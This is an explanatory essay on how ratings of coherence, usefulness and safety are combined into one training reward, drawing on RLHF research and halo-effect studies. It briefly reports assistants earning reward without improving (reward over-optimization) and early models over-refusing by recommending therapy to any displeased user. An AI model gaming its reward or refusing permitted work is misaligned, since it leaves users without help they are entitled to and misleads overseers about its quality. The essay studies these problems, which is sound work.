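# Rating AI outputs on separate values and combining the ratings into one reward

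## What does it mean to build one reward from several ratings?

Developers train the language models behind AI assistants partly on ratings. The model writes answers, people or other AI systems rate them, and training makes the highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Raters can give each answer one rating for overall quality, or separate ratings for dimensions such as coherence, usefulness and safety. The training step uses only one number per answer, called the reward, so a developer who collects several ratings needs a formula, called an aggregation function, to combine them.

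### From text predictor to assistant

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives, which is different from answering a question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models responded to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's base model, Llama 3.1 405B, continued with George W. Bush's name and then text about the governor of Florida, internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1, wrote two sentences about Bush's presidency and stopped.

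The usual method for turning a base model into an assistant dates from InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in 2022. OpenAI first fine-tuned the base model on roughly 10,000 examples of instructions with good responses to teach it the question-and-answer format. Then human raters compared alternative answers to about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI used their choices to train a reward model, a second model that predicts the score an answer would get. Finally, the assistant answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the assistant to make higher-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

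A reward model scores answers during training because people are too slow to do it. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) drew on about 506,000 prompts for the reinforcement step, too many for any team of raters to score each new answer as it appeared. But a reward model makes errors in predicting human judgement, and training hard to raise its score also exploits those errors. To see how soon this happens, Bai and colleagues split their comparison data in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained assistants against one reward model and checked them with the other. The two reward models agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used for training gave higher scores than the one used for checking, a sign that the assistant was earning reward without getting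 better.

A common safeguard is to charge the model for moving away from where it started:

reward = reward-model score − λ × drift

Drift here is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. It is calculated by taking the logarithm of how much more probable each of the trained model's answers has become since the start of training, then averaging over those answers. The constant λ sets how heavily drift is penalized. Bai and colleagues set λ to only 0.001, and drift typically stayed below 100, so the penalty usually lowered the reward by less than 0.1. They thought the penalty might be unnecessary. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, used a penalty for a different reason, to keep the model from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

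As of 2026, RLHF is one of several training stages. Much of the recent growth in training has been on tasks whose results a program can check, such as arithmetic and coding. Nobody has a program that can check whether an explanation is useful or an answer is safe, so developers still depend on ratings for those qualities.

### Learning a score from choices

Most reward models learn from comparisons. A rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, and the developer has to turn a large pile of such picks into scores. The standard tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a piece of statistics from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden strength, and that the chance of A beating B is A's strength divided by the two strengths added together. If each strength is written as e raised to a score s, this becomes

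P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(s(B) − s(A)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. An answer that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

The formula uses only the gap between scores. Adding 5 to every score changes no probability, so a score of zero has no particular meaning. This is harmless with a single reward model, but it becomes a problem when a developer trains one reward model for usefulness and another for safety and wants to combine their scores. A 2 from one model may not mean the same as a 2 from the other, and any formula that multiplies scores needs a meaningful zero.

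The alternative is to rate each answer by itself on a fixed scale, say from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent). The reward model then learns to predict the rating directly by minimizing the squared error, which is 1 if the rater gave a 4 and the model predicted 3. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) explains why comparisons are more popular. Ranking N answers yields N(N−1)/2 pairs to learn from, so four answers give six pairs but only four ratings. Ranking answers also takes less effort than assigning exact scores, and people do it more consistently.

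A comparison doesn't record how good either answer is. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer only has to be better than the other one, and both may be wrong. This is a serious problem for safety, since the milder of two harmful answers is still harmful. To address this, Glaese and colleagues let raters flag a set of answers as all low in quality and pushed the scores of those answers below zero. *Safe RLHF* (2023) adds a label, harmful or harmless, to each response alongside the ranking.

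### Why the training needs a single number

Reinforcement learning raises the probability of an answer if its reward is higher than answers usually get, and lowers it if not. If an answer has two scores that disagree, the algorithm can't determine whether to raise or lower the probability. *Safe RLHF* gives the example of two responses to the question "How to become a serial killer". The more complete response rates higher on helpfulness, and the other rates higher on harmlessness. Somebody has to decide how much each dimension counts before training can determine whether to make the more complete response more likely.

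Standard RLHF assumes that each rater has already combined the separate values into one judgment. Chaudhari and colleagues describe this as assuming that a single function, from an answer to a number, lies behind all the feedback. They doubt this assumption because one reward model averages over the raters, and the average may not match any rater's preferences. Lambert writes more bluntly that modelling preferences at best squeezes "a multi-dimensional reward landscape into a single scalar function".

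*Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of reward methods, covers other forms of feedback, such as written critiques, which carry more information than a score but may need further processing before a learning algorithm can use them. It also covers direct preference optimization, which trains the assistant directly on raters' choices without a reward model but still treats one answer in each pair as the winner.

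Every design reduces several values to one number, but the developer can choose where this happens. A rater who gives a single overall rating weighs the values in their head, so the developer can't see what drove the judgement. If raters score each value separately, the developer combines the scores using a written formula, which they can change.

### Four choices in a split design

Splitting the rating requires deciding which dimensions to use, who rates each one, how a model learns each score, and how to combine the scores.

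A poor set of dimensions rewards the wrong thing even if the raters rate perfectly. *LaMDA* (2022), a paper on a Google dialogue model, describes a trivial program that replies "I don't know" to every question and "Ok" to every statement. The program scores 70% on sensibleness, above some large dialogue models. The paper therefore also rates specificity and interestingness, and it separately measures safety and groundedness (whether known sources support what the model asserts). Dimensions can also be much narrower. Some developers now write a rubric for each prompt, a checklist that an AI grader (a language model) uses to score answers.

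Raters may be crowdworkers, specialists or AI graders, and they need not be the same for every dimension. According to Wu, human feedback rests on human judgement but is expensive, while automated feedback is cheap to scale but may be less well aligned. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) used people to compare responses for helpfulness and a language model to judge harmlessness.

The scores can come from Bradley-Terry comparisons, ratings on a scale, or a classifier that estimates the probability of a yes or a no. A classifier suits questions such as "did this answer break the rule?", and its output has a natural zero and maximum, which Bradley-Terry scores lack.

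The aggregation function may average the ratings, as the LaMDA team did with sensibleness, specificity and interestingness to get one figure for quality. It may also give the dimensions unequal weights. Lambert, for example, reproduces instructions for writing science rubrics with 7 to 20 items each, where desirable features carry a weight from 1 to 5 and common mistakes carry −1 or −2. Other functions multiply the scores, or treat one dimension as a limit that the model must stay within.

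### Two early designs

Two projects from 2022 set the pattern for much of the later work, and they split the rating at different points.

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic collected separate data on helpfulness and harmlessness. Crowdworkers held conversations with a model that offered two responses at every turn. In one task they asked for help and picked the more helpful and honest response. In the other they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response. The instructions mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The core dataset contained 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. The two kinds conflicted so strongly that a reward model trained mainly on one did much worse than chance on the other.

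Anthropic then trained a single reward model on the mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, with no explicit function for combining separate scores. No comparison had both labels, so the data didn't record how a person would weigh help against harm in the same answer. The balance depended on the proportions of the mix. Earlier in the project, many of the trained models recommended therapy or professional help to users who expressed any displeasure. The researchers partly fixed this by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning, which is an indirect way to set the trade-off.

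DeepMind's Sparrow, which Glaese and colleagues presented five months later, kept the scores separate for longer. One group of reward models predicted which response raters would prefer. A separate rule model estimated the probability that Sparrow had broken a given rule from a list of 23, which included rules against making threats and offering financial advice. The rule model was trained on data from raters who received one rule at a time, tried to get Sparrow to break it in conversation, and then reported whether it had.

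DeepMind kept the scores separate until the end, then combined them in two ways. During training, it rescaled the preference score and the average rule score to a common spread and added them, along with small automatic rewards for valid and concise replies. In use, Sparrow could draft eight replies and show the best one. For that selection, DeepMind scored each reply by using the Bradley-Terry formula to convert its preference score into the chance of beating an average reply, then multiplying that by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the reply followed each rule.

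Having two scores also let DeepMind test the effect of leaving one out. Training on preference alone made people like the replies much more, but it also increased rule-breaking. Adding the rule score reduced violations, as did adding hostile conversations to the training material, and doing both worked best. When people tried to make the finished system break a particular rule, it did so in 8% of conversations. The two scores were less separate than the design suggests, though. Many of the people who supplied preferences had never done the rule task, and Glaese and colleagues suspected that they sometimes chose rule-breaking replies without knowing it.

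### One question, four answers

We can compare the formulas using one example. A user asks an assistant how burglars choose houses. The user could be a worried homeowner or a burglar, and the assistant usually cannot tell which. Four possible answers each get a score from 0 to 1 on three dimensions. Coherence is how well the answer's parts fit together, usefulness is how far it serves what the user is trying to do, and safety is how far it avoids enabling or causing harm. Most papers call the last two helpfulness and harmlessness.

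| Answer | Coherence | Usefulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: detailed and operational | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| B: a general overview | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| C: a flat refusal | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| D: a rambling overview | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The scores are invented. Higher is better in every column, so A's 0.2 for safety means it is risky. C is a refusal, but it gets 0.9 for coherence because it is well written. D has much the same content as B, but its prose is muddled. Different formulas applied to these same scores rank the four answers differently.

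## Why ask for several ratings instead of one overall judgement?

The burglary table requires somebody to score each answer on coherence, usefulness and safety. A developer could spend less by showing raters the four answers and asking which is best. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) paid crowdworkers £0.30 to rate the overall quality of a pair of answers and £0.60 to check a pair for a list of errors.

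Developers who ask for separate ratings hope to see how usefulness trades off against safety, and to get more consistent judgements. They also hope to change how much each value counts later without collecting new ratings, and to send each question to the people best able to answer it. The evidence for these benefits is uneven, and the most direct experiments date from 2023 and used models much weaker than today's.

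### What an overall rating hides

A rater might prefer B, the general overview, to A, the detailed answer, because she thinks A is dangerous or just because she finds it too long. The developer learns only that she preferred B. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025) gives an example much like the serial-killer question, in which one response starts to explain how to get effective poisons and the other refuses. An overall preference for the refusal doesn't record that the explanation was more helpful. *Prosa* (2026), a benchmark built from Brazilian Portuguese chats, argues that only a strong AI grader can reliably merge many dimensions into one score.

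Hosking and colleagues tried to work out how people weigh different qualities when they give one overall rating. They collected 900 texts, most from four language models and the rest human-written references. The tasks were summarizing news articles, describing products and explaining how to do things. One group of crowdworkers rated each text's overall quality from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. A different group answered yes or no to whether the text had each of ten types of error: being harmful, being ungrammatical, overstepping what a chatbot can do, repeating itself, refusing a reasonable request, ignoring formatting instructions, going off topic, stating something false, misrepresenting the request or contradicting itself.

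The researchers then fitted a Lasso regression, which estimates how much each type of error lowers the overall score and sets the weakest effects to zero. Six of the ten types had an effect. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score the most. False statements and misrepresentations of the request lowered it much less, even though the crowdworkers reported false statements in about 6% of answers and refusals in about 2%. A developer who trained on these overall scores would penalize refusal more heavily than falsehood without deciding to.

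The low weight on false statements may mean that raters noticed the errors and didn't mind, or that they didn't notice them. Missed errors are probably at least part of the explanation, because only the error-checkers were instructed to look facts up. An overall score doesn't show whether a rater missed an error or didn't mind it. The experiment also provides little evidence about how people weigh usefulness against safety, since fewer than 1% of the answers were harmful and harmfulness got no weight in the regression.

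Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what a reward model learns when raters compare answers using different criteria and the data doesn't record which ones. They proved that, with unlimited data and every pair equally likely to be compared, a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of beating the others.

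Suppose raters compare the burglary answers on usefulness half the time and on safety the other half, and always follow the scores in the table. A wins every comparison on usefulness and loses every one on safety, so its Borda count is 0.5. B beats two of the other three answers on usefulness. On safety it beats A, ties with D and loses to C. Its count is 0.58, the highest of the four.

If A's safety score rises from 0.2 to 0.85, A is almost as safe as B and much more useful, but B stays in first place because A still loses every safety comparison. Averaging the usefulness and safety scores would put A ahead, by 0.875 to 0.75. The ranking also depends on the mix of questions. With the original scores, A overtakes B once more than 60% of the comparisons are about usefulness.

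A single overall question can produce the same mixture if some raters judge usefulness and others judge safety. To see the practical effect, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained three reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving a harmful response. Each jailbreak came with one safe and one harmful response.

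| Training comparisons | Preferred the harmful response | Matched raters' choices on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, mixed together | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The mixed model preferred the harmful response a quarter of the time, a rate nobody had chosen. The researchers reduced it to 13.4% by training a model to predict a range of scores for each response and judging responses by the low end. Accuracy on helpfulness fell slightly, to 66.2%. So a developer can detect some of the hidden conflict in mixed data. The more obvious remedy is to train separate models and combine them explicitly, but as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out, that requires knowing which question each rater was answering.

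An overall rating loses less information when the dimensions rarely conflict. *SpeechCritic* (2026) compared people's overall preferences between speech samples with their votes on five dimensions. A formula that weighted each dimension separately predicted the overall winner 92.1% of the time, and adding up the votes did at least as well. On a set of English–Spanish comparisons, where raters agreed less, adding up the votes predicted 82.6% of the winners. I would not expect this to work as well for usefulness and safety on a question about poisons, where the two can conflict.

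### Are separate questions easier to answer consistently?

The most direct evidence comes from *Safe RLHF*, in which crowdworkers compared responses. They agreed with each other more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately (69.00% and 66.53% of the time, respectively) than when they gave one combined preference (61.65%). When the researchers inspected 10% of the labels, they approved at least 90% of the separate judgements but less than 80% of the combined ones.

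These differences are larger than they look, because two people who choose between two responses by tossing a coin will agree half the time. Measured from that baseline, 61.65% is about 23% of the way to perfect agreement, and 69.00% is 38% of the way. But some of the disagreement on the combined question may have been real. Two people who weigh help and harm differently will disagree about the poisons example however carefully they read it. Agreement is higher on separate questions partly because raters don't have to settle that conflict. The developer has to settle it instead, when choosing the formula that combines the ratings.

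People are also inconsistent in their own judgements. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants gave their overall preferences again after three days and chose the same side in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one response much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some ratings reflect weak preferences, or none at all. If a rater has no real view about a pair of answers, asking three questions instead of one just produces more noise.

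Recent work suggests that the benefit depends on the dimension. For *CQA-Eval*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) hired six physicians to rate 300 answers to patients' questions. The physicians rated correctness, relevance and communication of risks separately, sometimes for a whole answer and sometimes for one sentence at a time. The table gives their agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The sentence ratings have two figures because the researchers scored them in two ways.

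| Dimension | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 or 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 or 0.29 |
| Communication of risks | 0.24 | 0.43 or 0.27 |

Bologna and colleagues suggest that a rater can check a factual claim within one sentence, but has to read the whole answer to judge its relevance or notice a missing warning. Rating by sentence also took almost twice as long, at 460 seconds per answer compared with 239. Communication of risks is the closest of the three dimensions to safety, and the physicians agreed poorly on it under both methods, so a dimension can be hard to judge even when it has its own question.

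Results for AI graders are mixed too. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) expected AI graders to match people better on separate criteria than on an overall score. They measured how similarly the AI graders and people ranked student essays, with 1 meaning an identical order. On one set of argumentative essays, GPT-4o's agreement with people was 0.44 for overall quality and higher on four of five separate criteria. Llama 3.1 70B's was 0.58 for overall quality and lower on all five. Adding context and three example essays to the criteria didn't help Llama. It helped GPT-4o more than splitting the score did, raising its agreement on all five criteria to between 0.47 and 0.55.

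*Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) tested a different kind of splitting, in which an AI grader checks an answer claim by claim against a reference text. On two datasets, judging the whole answer was more accurate than checking each claim, by as much as 15.5 percentage points. On a third, checking each claim was at least as accurate. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey that generally favours splitting, warns that splitting can make omissions harder to detect. These results concern pieces of an answer, so they may not carry over to separate values such as usefulness and safety.

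### Errors in the separate ratings

Separate ratings have errors of their own, and Hosking and colleagues found two kinds. As an attention check, they sometimes showed raters a response that the same model had written to a different prompt. Raters correctly marked this response down for relevance and gave it the lower overall score over 97% of the time. But they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in it, even though answering the wrong prompt doesn't make a statement false. The researchers suspected that raters formed a general impression first and let it influence the other ratings. Psychologists call this the halo effect, and it may also explain why the crowdworkers in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) came close to rating a single quality when they scored summaries on four criteria.

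The other problem was tone. Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to write either cautiously or authoritatively, then checked a sample of the answers themselves. Crowdworkers reported the fewest factual errors in the authoritative answers, which contained the most. They reported errors in 2.2% of these answers, while the researchers found them in 24.6%. The figures were 4.3% and 20.3% for answers written with no instruction about tone, and 7.1% and 12.5% for cautious answers.

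This happened even though the raters were asked specifically about factual accuracy and told to look things up. Overall quality scores also rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68), so training on either kind of rating could teach an assistant to sound sure of itself. With separate ratings, though, the developer can at least give the factual question to someone who will check the answer.

Asking the same person for both kinds of rating creates another difficulty, because checking for errors can change what they mean by quality. When crowdworkers gave an overall score after checking for a list of errors, their scores followed those errors more closely than the scores of people who had never seen the list. This is a good reason to use different people for the two tasks, as Hosking and colleagues did in their main comparison.

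### Changing the weights later

If the developer adds up the usefulness and safety scores in the burglary example, B wins by 1.5 to 1.1. If the developer decides that usefulness should count three times as much, A wins by 2.9 to 2.7, and nobody has to rate anything again. With only the overall preference for B over A, the developer couldn't work out which would win under the new weights.

In one experiment, *Safe RLHF* trained assistants with seven different fixed weights on safety, from 0.01 to 100, using the same helpfulness and harmlessness ratings each time. With a single overall preference, the researchers would have had to write new instructions and pay for new labels for each balance.

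Changing the weights still means training the assistant again, and the old ratings may not cover the kinds of answers the new assistant writes. When Meta trained Llama 2-Chat in 2023, it found that reward models could quickly lose accuracy on kinds of answers they had not seen, so it collected new comparisons every week. A developer can probably make small adjustments with existing ratings, but a big shift towards usefulness may produce answers of a kind that no rater has judged for safety.

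### Separate raters and separate reward models

Splitting the rating lets a developer use different instructions and raters for each dimension. Meta wrote separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety when it collected comparisons for Llama 2-Chat. For safety, it told raters to concentrate on adversarial prompts and also had them label whether each response was safe.

The best rater can vary even between criteria that sound similar. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared AI graders with human experts on 100 samples. The AI graders' majority verdict matched the experts' overall preference 69.2% of the time. Individual graders matched the experts 78–84% of the time on whether a response addressed the requirements, but only 50–66% of the time on clear execution. With these separate figures, a developer could give the first criterion to an AI grader and the second to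 people, which the overall figure alone would not have suggested.

Meta also trained two reward models for Llama 2-Chat, one for helpfulness and one for safety, because it suspected that a single model would struggle with both. It tested how often each model picked the response that raters preferred. A preference is "clear-cut" here if the rater called one response significantly better.

| Test comparisons | Safety model | Helpfulness model |
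|---|---|---|
| Safety, all | 64.5% | 62.8% |
| Safety, clear-cut | 94.3% | 89.9% |
| Helpfulness, all | 56.2% | 63.2% |
| Helpfulness, clear-cut | 64.6% | 80.7% |

Each model did best on its own kind of comparison, but the helpfulness model was only 1.7 points behind on safety. That gap is surprisingly small, given that Anthropic's reward models did much worse than chance on the kind of comparison they had seen little of. The training data probably explains much of it. Meta included safety comparisons in the helpfulness model's training data, while helpfulness comparisons made up only 10% of the safety model's. Both models were therefore trained on a mixture of the two kinds, in different proportions, so the test doesn't compare separate reward models with one trained on overall judgements.

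*PKU-SafeRLHF*, a dataset from a related Peking University project, comes closer to that comparison. It contains 166,800 preference comparisons, and for the same pairs of answers it has both an overall preference and separate preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness. Ji and colleagues used each kind to train three small Llama-based models, then measured how often the trained version beat the original. Models trained on overall preferences won 81–84% of comparisons on helpfulness and 86–89% on harmlessness. Training on separate preferences raised the helpfulness range to 87–88%. On harmlessness, it barely improved one model's result (86.5% against 86.1%) but raised the other two by more than five points, to 92.5% and 94.0%.

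The researchers changed the training method along with the ratings. They used standard RLHF for the overall preferences and *Safe RLHF*, which treats safety as a limit, for the separate ones. Some or all of the improvement could have come from the change in method.

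## Can raters judge coherence, usefulness and safety independently?

Separate scores are worth collecting only if they can rank answers differently. Suppose a rater finds answer A in the burglary example alarming and so gives it 0.5 for usefulness instead of 0.9. B, the general overview, then scores higher than A on both usefulness (0.6 to 0.5) and safety (0.9 to 0.2), so no weighting of the two can put A first. The developer can't use these scores to trade A's usefulness against B's safety.

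### Halo or real similarity?

The rater's alarm is an example of the halo effect, which the psychologist Edward Thorndike documented in 1920. The halo effect makes ratings correlate, but they can also correlate because good answers are often good in several ways. For example, D, the rambling overview, scores low on both coherence and usefulness, and its muddled prose may well make it less useful.

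A small calculation shows the problem. Suppose each rating is the answer's true quality on that dimension plus a general impression that the rater adds to both:

usefulness rating = true usefulness + impression

coherence rating = true coherence + impression

Suppose true usefulness and true coherence are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, and the rater's overall impression adds a variance of 0.5 to both ratings. Each rating then has a variance of 1.5, of which 0.5 is shared, so the two ratings correlate at 0.5/1.5, or 0.33. A rater with no halo effect would produce the same correlation if true usefulness and true coherence correlated at 0.33.

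Researchers therefore need more than the correlation. They can deliberately change one quality and see whether ratings of the others change, as Hosking and colleagues did with answers to the wrong prompt. They can also try to remove the part of the correlation that reflects real similarity between the qualities. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) fitted a statistical model that estimates how good each essay is, how harsh each rater is and how difficult each criterion is, then predicts every score from those estimates. The difference between the actual and predicted score is called the residual. If a rater's residuals on different criteria rise and fall together, Sunkavalli counts that as halo. AI graders' raw scores on different criteria correlated at 0.48 to 0.79, but their residuals correlated at only 0.15 to 0.49.

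### Five attributes in HelpSteer2

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), from the chip maker NVIDIA, is one of the most detailed public records of people rating answers on separate dimensions. It covers 10,681 prompts, most of them shared by ChatGPT users, with two answers each. Raters scored each answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. At least three people rated each answer, compared with one in NVIDIA's earlier HelpSteer dataset, and two more joined if the first three disagreed strongly about helpfulness.

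NVIDIA measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa. This statistic squares the gap between two raters' scores, so a 0 against a 4 counts 16 times as much as a 0 against a 1. It then compares the average squared gap with the one that chance would produce:

kappa = 1 − (actual average squared gap ÷ average squared gap expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. If chance would produce an average squared gap of 1.0 between ratings and the actual average is 0.3, kappa is 0.7.

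| Attribute | Agreement at first | After improvements | After final filtering | Mean score | Correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 | 2.87 | 1 |
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 | 2.96 | 0.943 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 | 3.64 | 0.498 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 | 1.70 | 0.181 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 | 2.00 | 0.060 |

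Some of the improvement came from better instructions. NVIDIA clarified awkward cases, such as whether coherence covers earlier turns of a conversation, and removed raters who often disagreed with the others. But it also kept only the three closest ratings for each answer, which automatically raises agreement. Finally, it dropped answers whose helpfulness ratings were still more than two points apart. In all, NVIDIA discarded about half the ratings it had collected, so the kappas in the last column are higher than ordinary raters would produce.

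Coherence had the lowest agreement after the improvements, with a kappa of 0.387, although the raters were probably no further apart on coherence than on helpfulness. Most coherence scores are near the top of the scale, so two scores picked at random would be close anyway, and even small gaps between raters lower kappa a lot. Based on the published spread of the scores, chance would produce an average squared gap of about 0.84 for coherence and 3.23 for helpfulness. Combined with the final kappas, that implies actual squared gaps of roughly 0.5 and 0.7. These estimates are rough because the published spreads describe scores already combined across raters. The responses differed little in coherence, which Wang and colleagues attribute to stronger models, since the average coherence score in the original HelpSteer was 3.30.

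Correctness has the opposite problem. Raters agreed well on it, but it correlated with helpfulness at 0.943, so either score predicts 89% of the variance in the other. Wang and colleagues argue that when nearly every answer is coherent, helpfulness depends largely on correctness. That is plausible, and the correlation was lower (0.853) in HelpSteer, where answers were less coherent. But the same people rated all five attributes, so a halo effect could also have contributed.

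Raters who overrated an answer's helpfulness may also have tended to overrate its correctness. Averaging three ratings that agree with a kappa of 0.79 gives a reliability of about 0.92, by a standard formula (3 × 0.79 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.79)). If raters' errors on helpfulness and correctness were unrelated, the two averages could correlate at no more than about 0.92, even if the two qualities were identical. The actual correlation is slightly higher, but the margin is too small to prove much.

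The low correlations for complexity and verbosity don't rule out a halo effect. Calling an answer complex or verbose isn't praise, so a rater who likes the answer has no particular reason to rate it higher on either attribute.

NVIDIA trained a reward model to predict all five attributes, then combined three of them into a "goodness score" for training assistants:

goodness = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

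Wang and colleagues chose these weights because they best separated good responses from bad ones on RewardBench, a public test of reward models. Helpfulness and correctness, which measure almost the same thing here, get 1.45 of the total weight of 1.90. Coherence gets 24% of the weight but has less influence than that because its scores vary little. An answer one standard deviation better than average on each value gains 1.02 points for correctness, 0.83 for helpfulness and 0.29 for coherence. If the reward model's predictions vary as much as the raters' scores did, coherence has about 14% of the influence.

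### Does the reward model need all five?

A few months later, NVIDIA researchers tested whether the extra attributes helped. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) trained two reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model, one to predict all five attributes and the other to predict helpfulness alone. The RewardBench scores show how often each reward model rated the better of two responses higher, across 2,985 prompts.

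| RewardBench category | Helpfulness only | Five attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.2% | 95.0% |
| Chat-Hard (good against great answers) | 84.2% | 85.5% |
| Safety | 94.6% | 94.0% |
| Reasoning | 95.8% | 95.1% |
| Overall | 93.0% | 92.4% |

The five-attribute model did better only on the hard chat comparisons, by 1.3 points. Differences this small could be due to chance, but learning the other four attributes clearly brought no large benefit. The helpfulness-only model is also simpler, because it gives a single score and nobody has to choose weights. NVIDIA's best reward model in that study, which scored 94.1%, was the helpfulness-only version with further training on direct comparisons.

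This result is evidence against splitting, but the experiment tested only how many scores a reward model should learn, not how many questions raters should answer. The raters had still answered all five questions, and thinking about correctness and coherence may have made their helpfulness scores more careful, much as checking for errors changed people's overall scores in the work by Hosking and colleagues. RewardBench also has a fixed right answer for every pair, so it doesn't measure the benefit of being able to change the weights later.

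HelpSteer2 also doesn't test whether people can separate usefulness from safety. None of its five attributes is safety, and NVIDIA excluded content that raters flagged as unsafe. But the helpfulness-only model still did well on RewardBench's safety comparisons, in which one response refuses an unsafe request and the other complies. When an earlier HelpSteer2 model did well on the same comparisons, Wang and colleagues suggested that helpfulness and safety tend to go together. If so, adding a safety score to such a helpfulness score will count safety twice.

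### How much halo do AI graders show?

AI graders now do much of this rating. Sunkavalli's August 2026 audit covers 12 of them, from four providers, on 2,377 student essays. Sunkavalli pre-registered the audit, fixing the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting any data.

AI graders appeared to show more halo than people in the planned comparison, but the two groups had scored different essays on different criteria. The AI graders' residuals correlated at 0.264 on average, against 0.148 for trained human raters, a difference just above the preset margin of 0.10. The AI graders had scored Portuguese essays on the five criteria of Brazil's national school-leaving exam, while the human raters had scored two sets of English essays. The human figure was also an average of two results, close to zero for one set of essays and 0.26 for the other.

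An outside reviewer questioned the mismatch, so Sunkavalli had the AI graders score the English essays on the human raters' criteria, which reversed the result.

| English essays | AI graders, range | AI graders, median | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07–0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27–0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No AI grader showed more halo than the worse of the two human raters on either set, but Sunkavalli leaves open whether AI graders are better. The same human ratings had halo values of 0.00 to 0.26 when analysed alone and 0.36 to 0.59 when analysed together with the AI graders' scores, so halo values from different studies are not comparable. Sunkavalli also notes that a different first result might never have prompted the check.

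The differences between AI graders are easier to trust because all 12 scored the same Portuguese essays on the same criteria. Halo ranged from 0.15 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.49 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. A developer can probably reduce halo by choosing a different grader.

### Judging criteria together or one at a time

One remedy is to ask about each criterion in a separate call, so that the grader never sees its other scores. When Sunkavalli tried this with six cheap graders, halo fell for five of them, and the median across all six fell from 0.31 to 0.16.

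Separate calls also avoid rubric interference, a related problem in which the verdict on one criterion depends on which others are in the list. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), by researchers at Peking University and Tencent, compared AI graders' verdicts on criteria judged separately and together. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with a checklist for each, the open model Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict both ways on 89% of individual criteria. But the differences add up over a checklist, and every verdict matched in only 36% of conversations. Random variation can't explain this, since the graders gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time when they repeated an evaluation.

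Short lists had the same problem. On a dataset with three fixed criteria, each scored from 1 to 5, Qwen3-32B's scores on all three were the same both ways for only 41% of answers. This test is the closest match to rating coherence, usefulness and safety in one call. The average change in Qwen3-32B's scores grew with the number of criteria, from 0.20 points with two to 0.36 with eight, on a set of scientific questions scored from 0 to 4. Changing the order of the criteria or adding irrelevant ones also changed verdicts.

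Criteria can interfere with each other in ways other than halo, which moves scores in the same direction. In one example, a grader judged an answer to a fill-in-the-blank question about business ethics. When it judged the criteria together, the comprehension score rose from 3 to 4 while the factuality score fell from 3 to 2.

Verdicts can be more consistent without being more accurate. The same study used GPT-4.1's verdicts as a reference. Qwen3-32B matched the reference slightly more often when it judged criteria separately (83.0%, against 81.5% together), but the smaller Qwen3-8B matched it more often when it judged them together (77.3%, against 72.9% separately). The researchers acknowledge that seeing related criteria can give a grader useful context.

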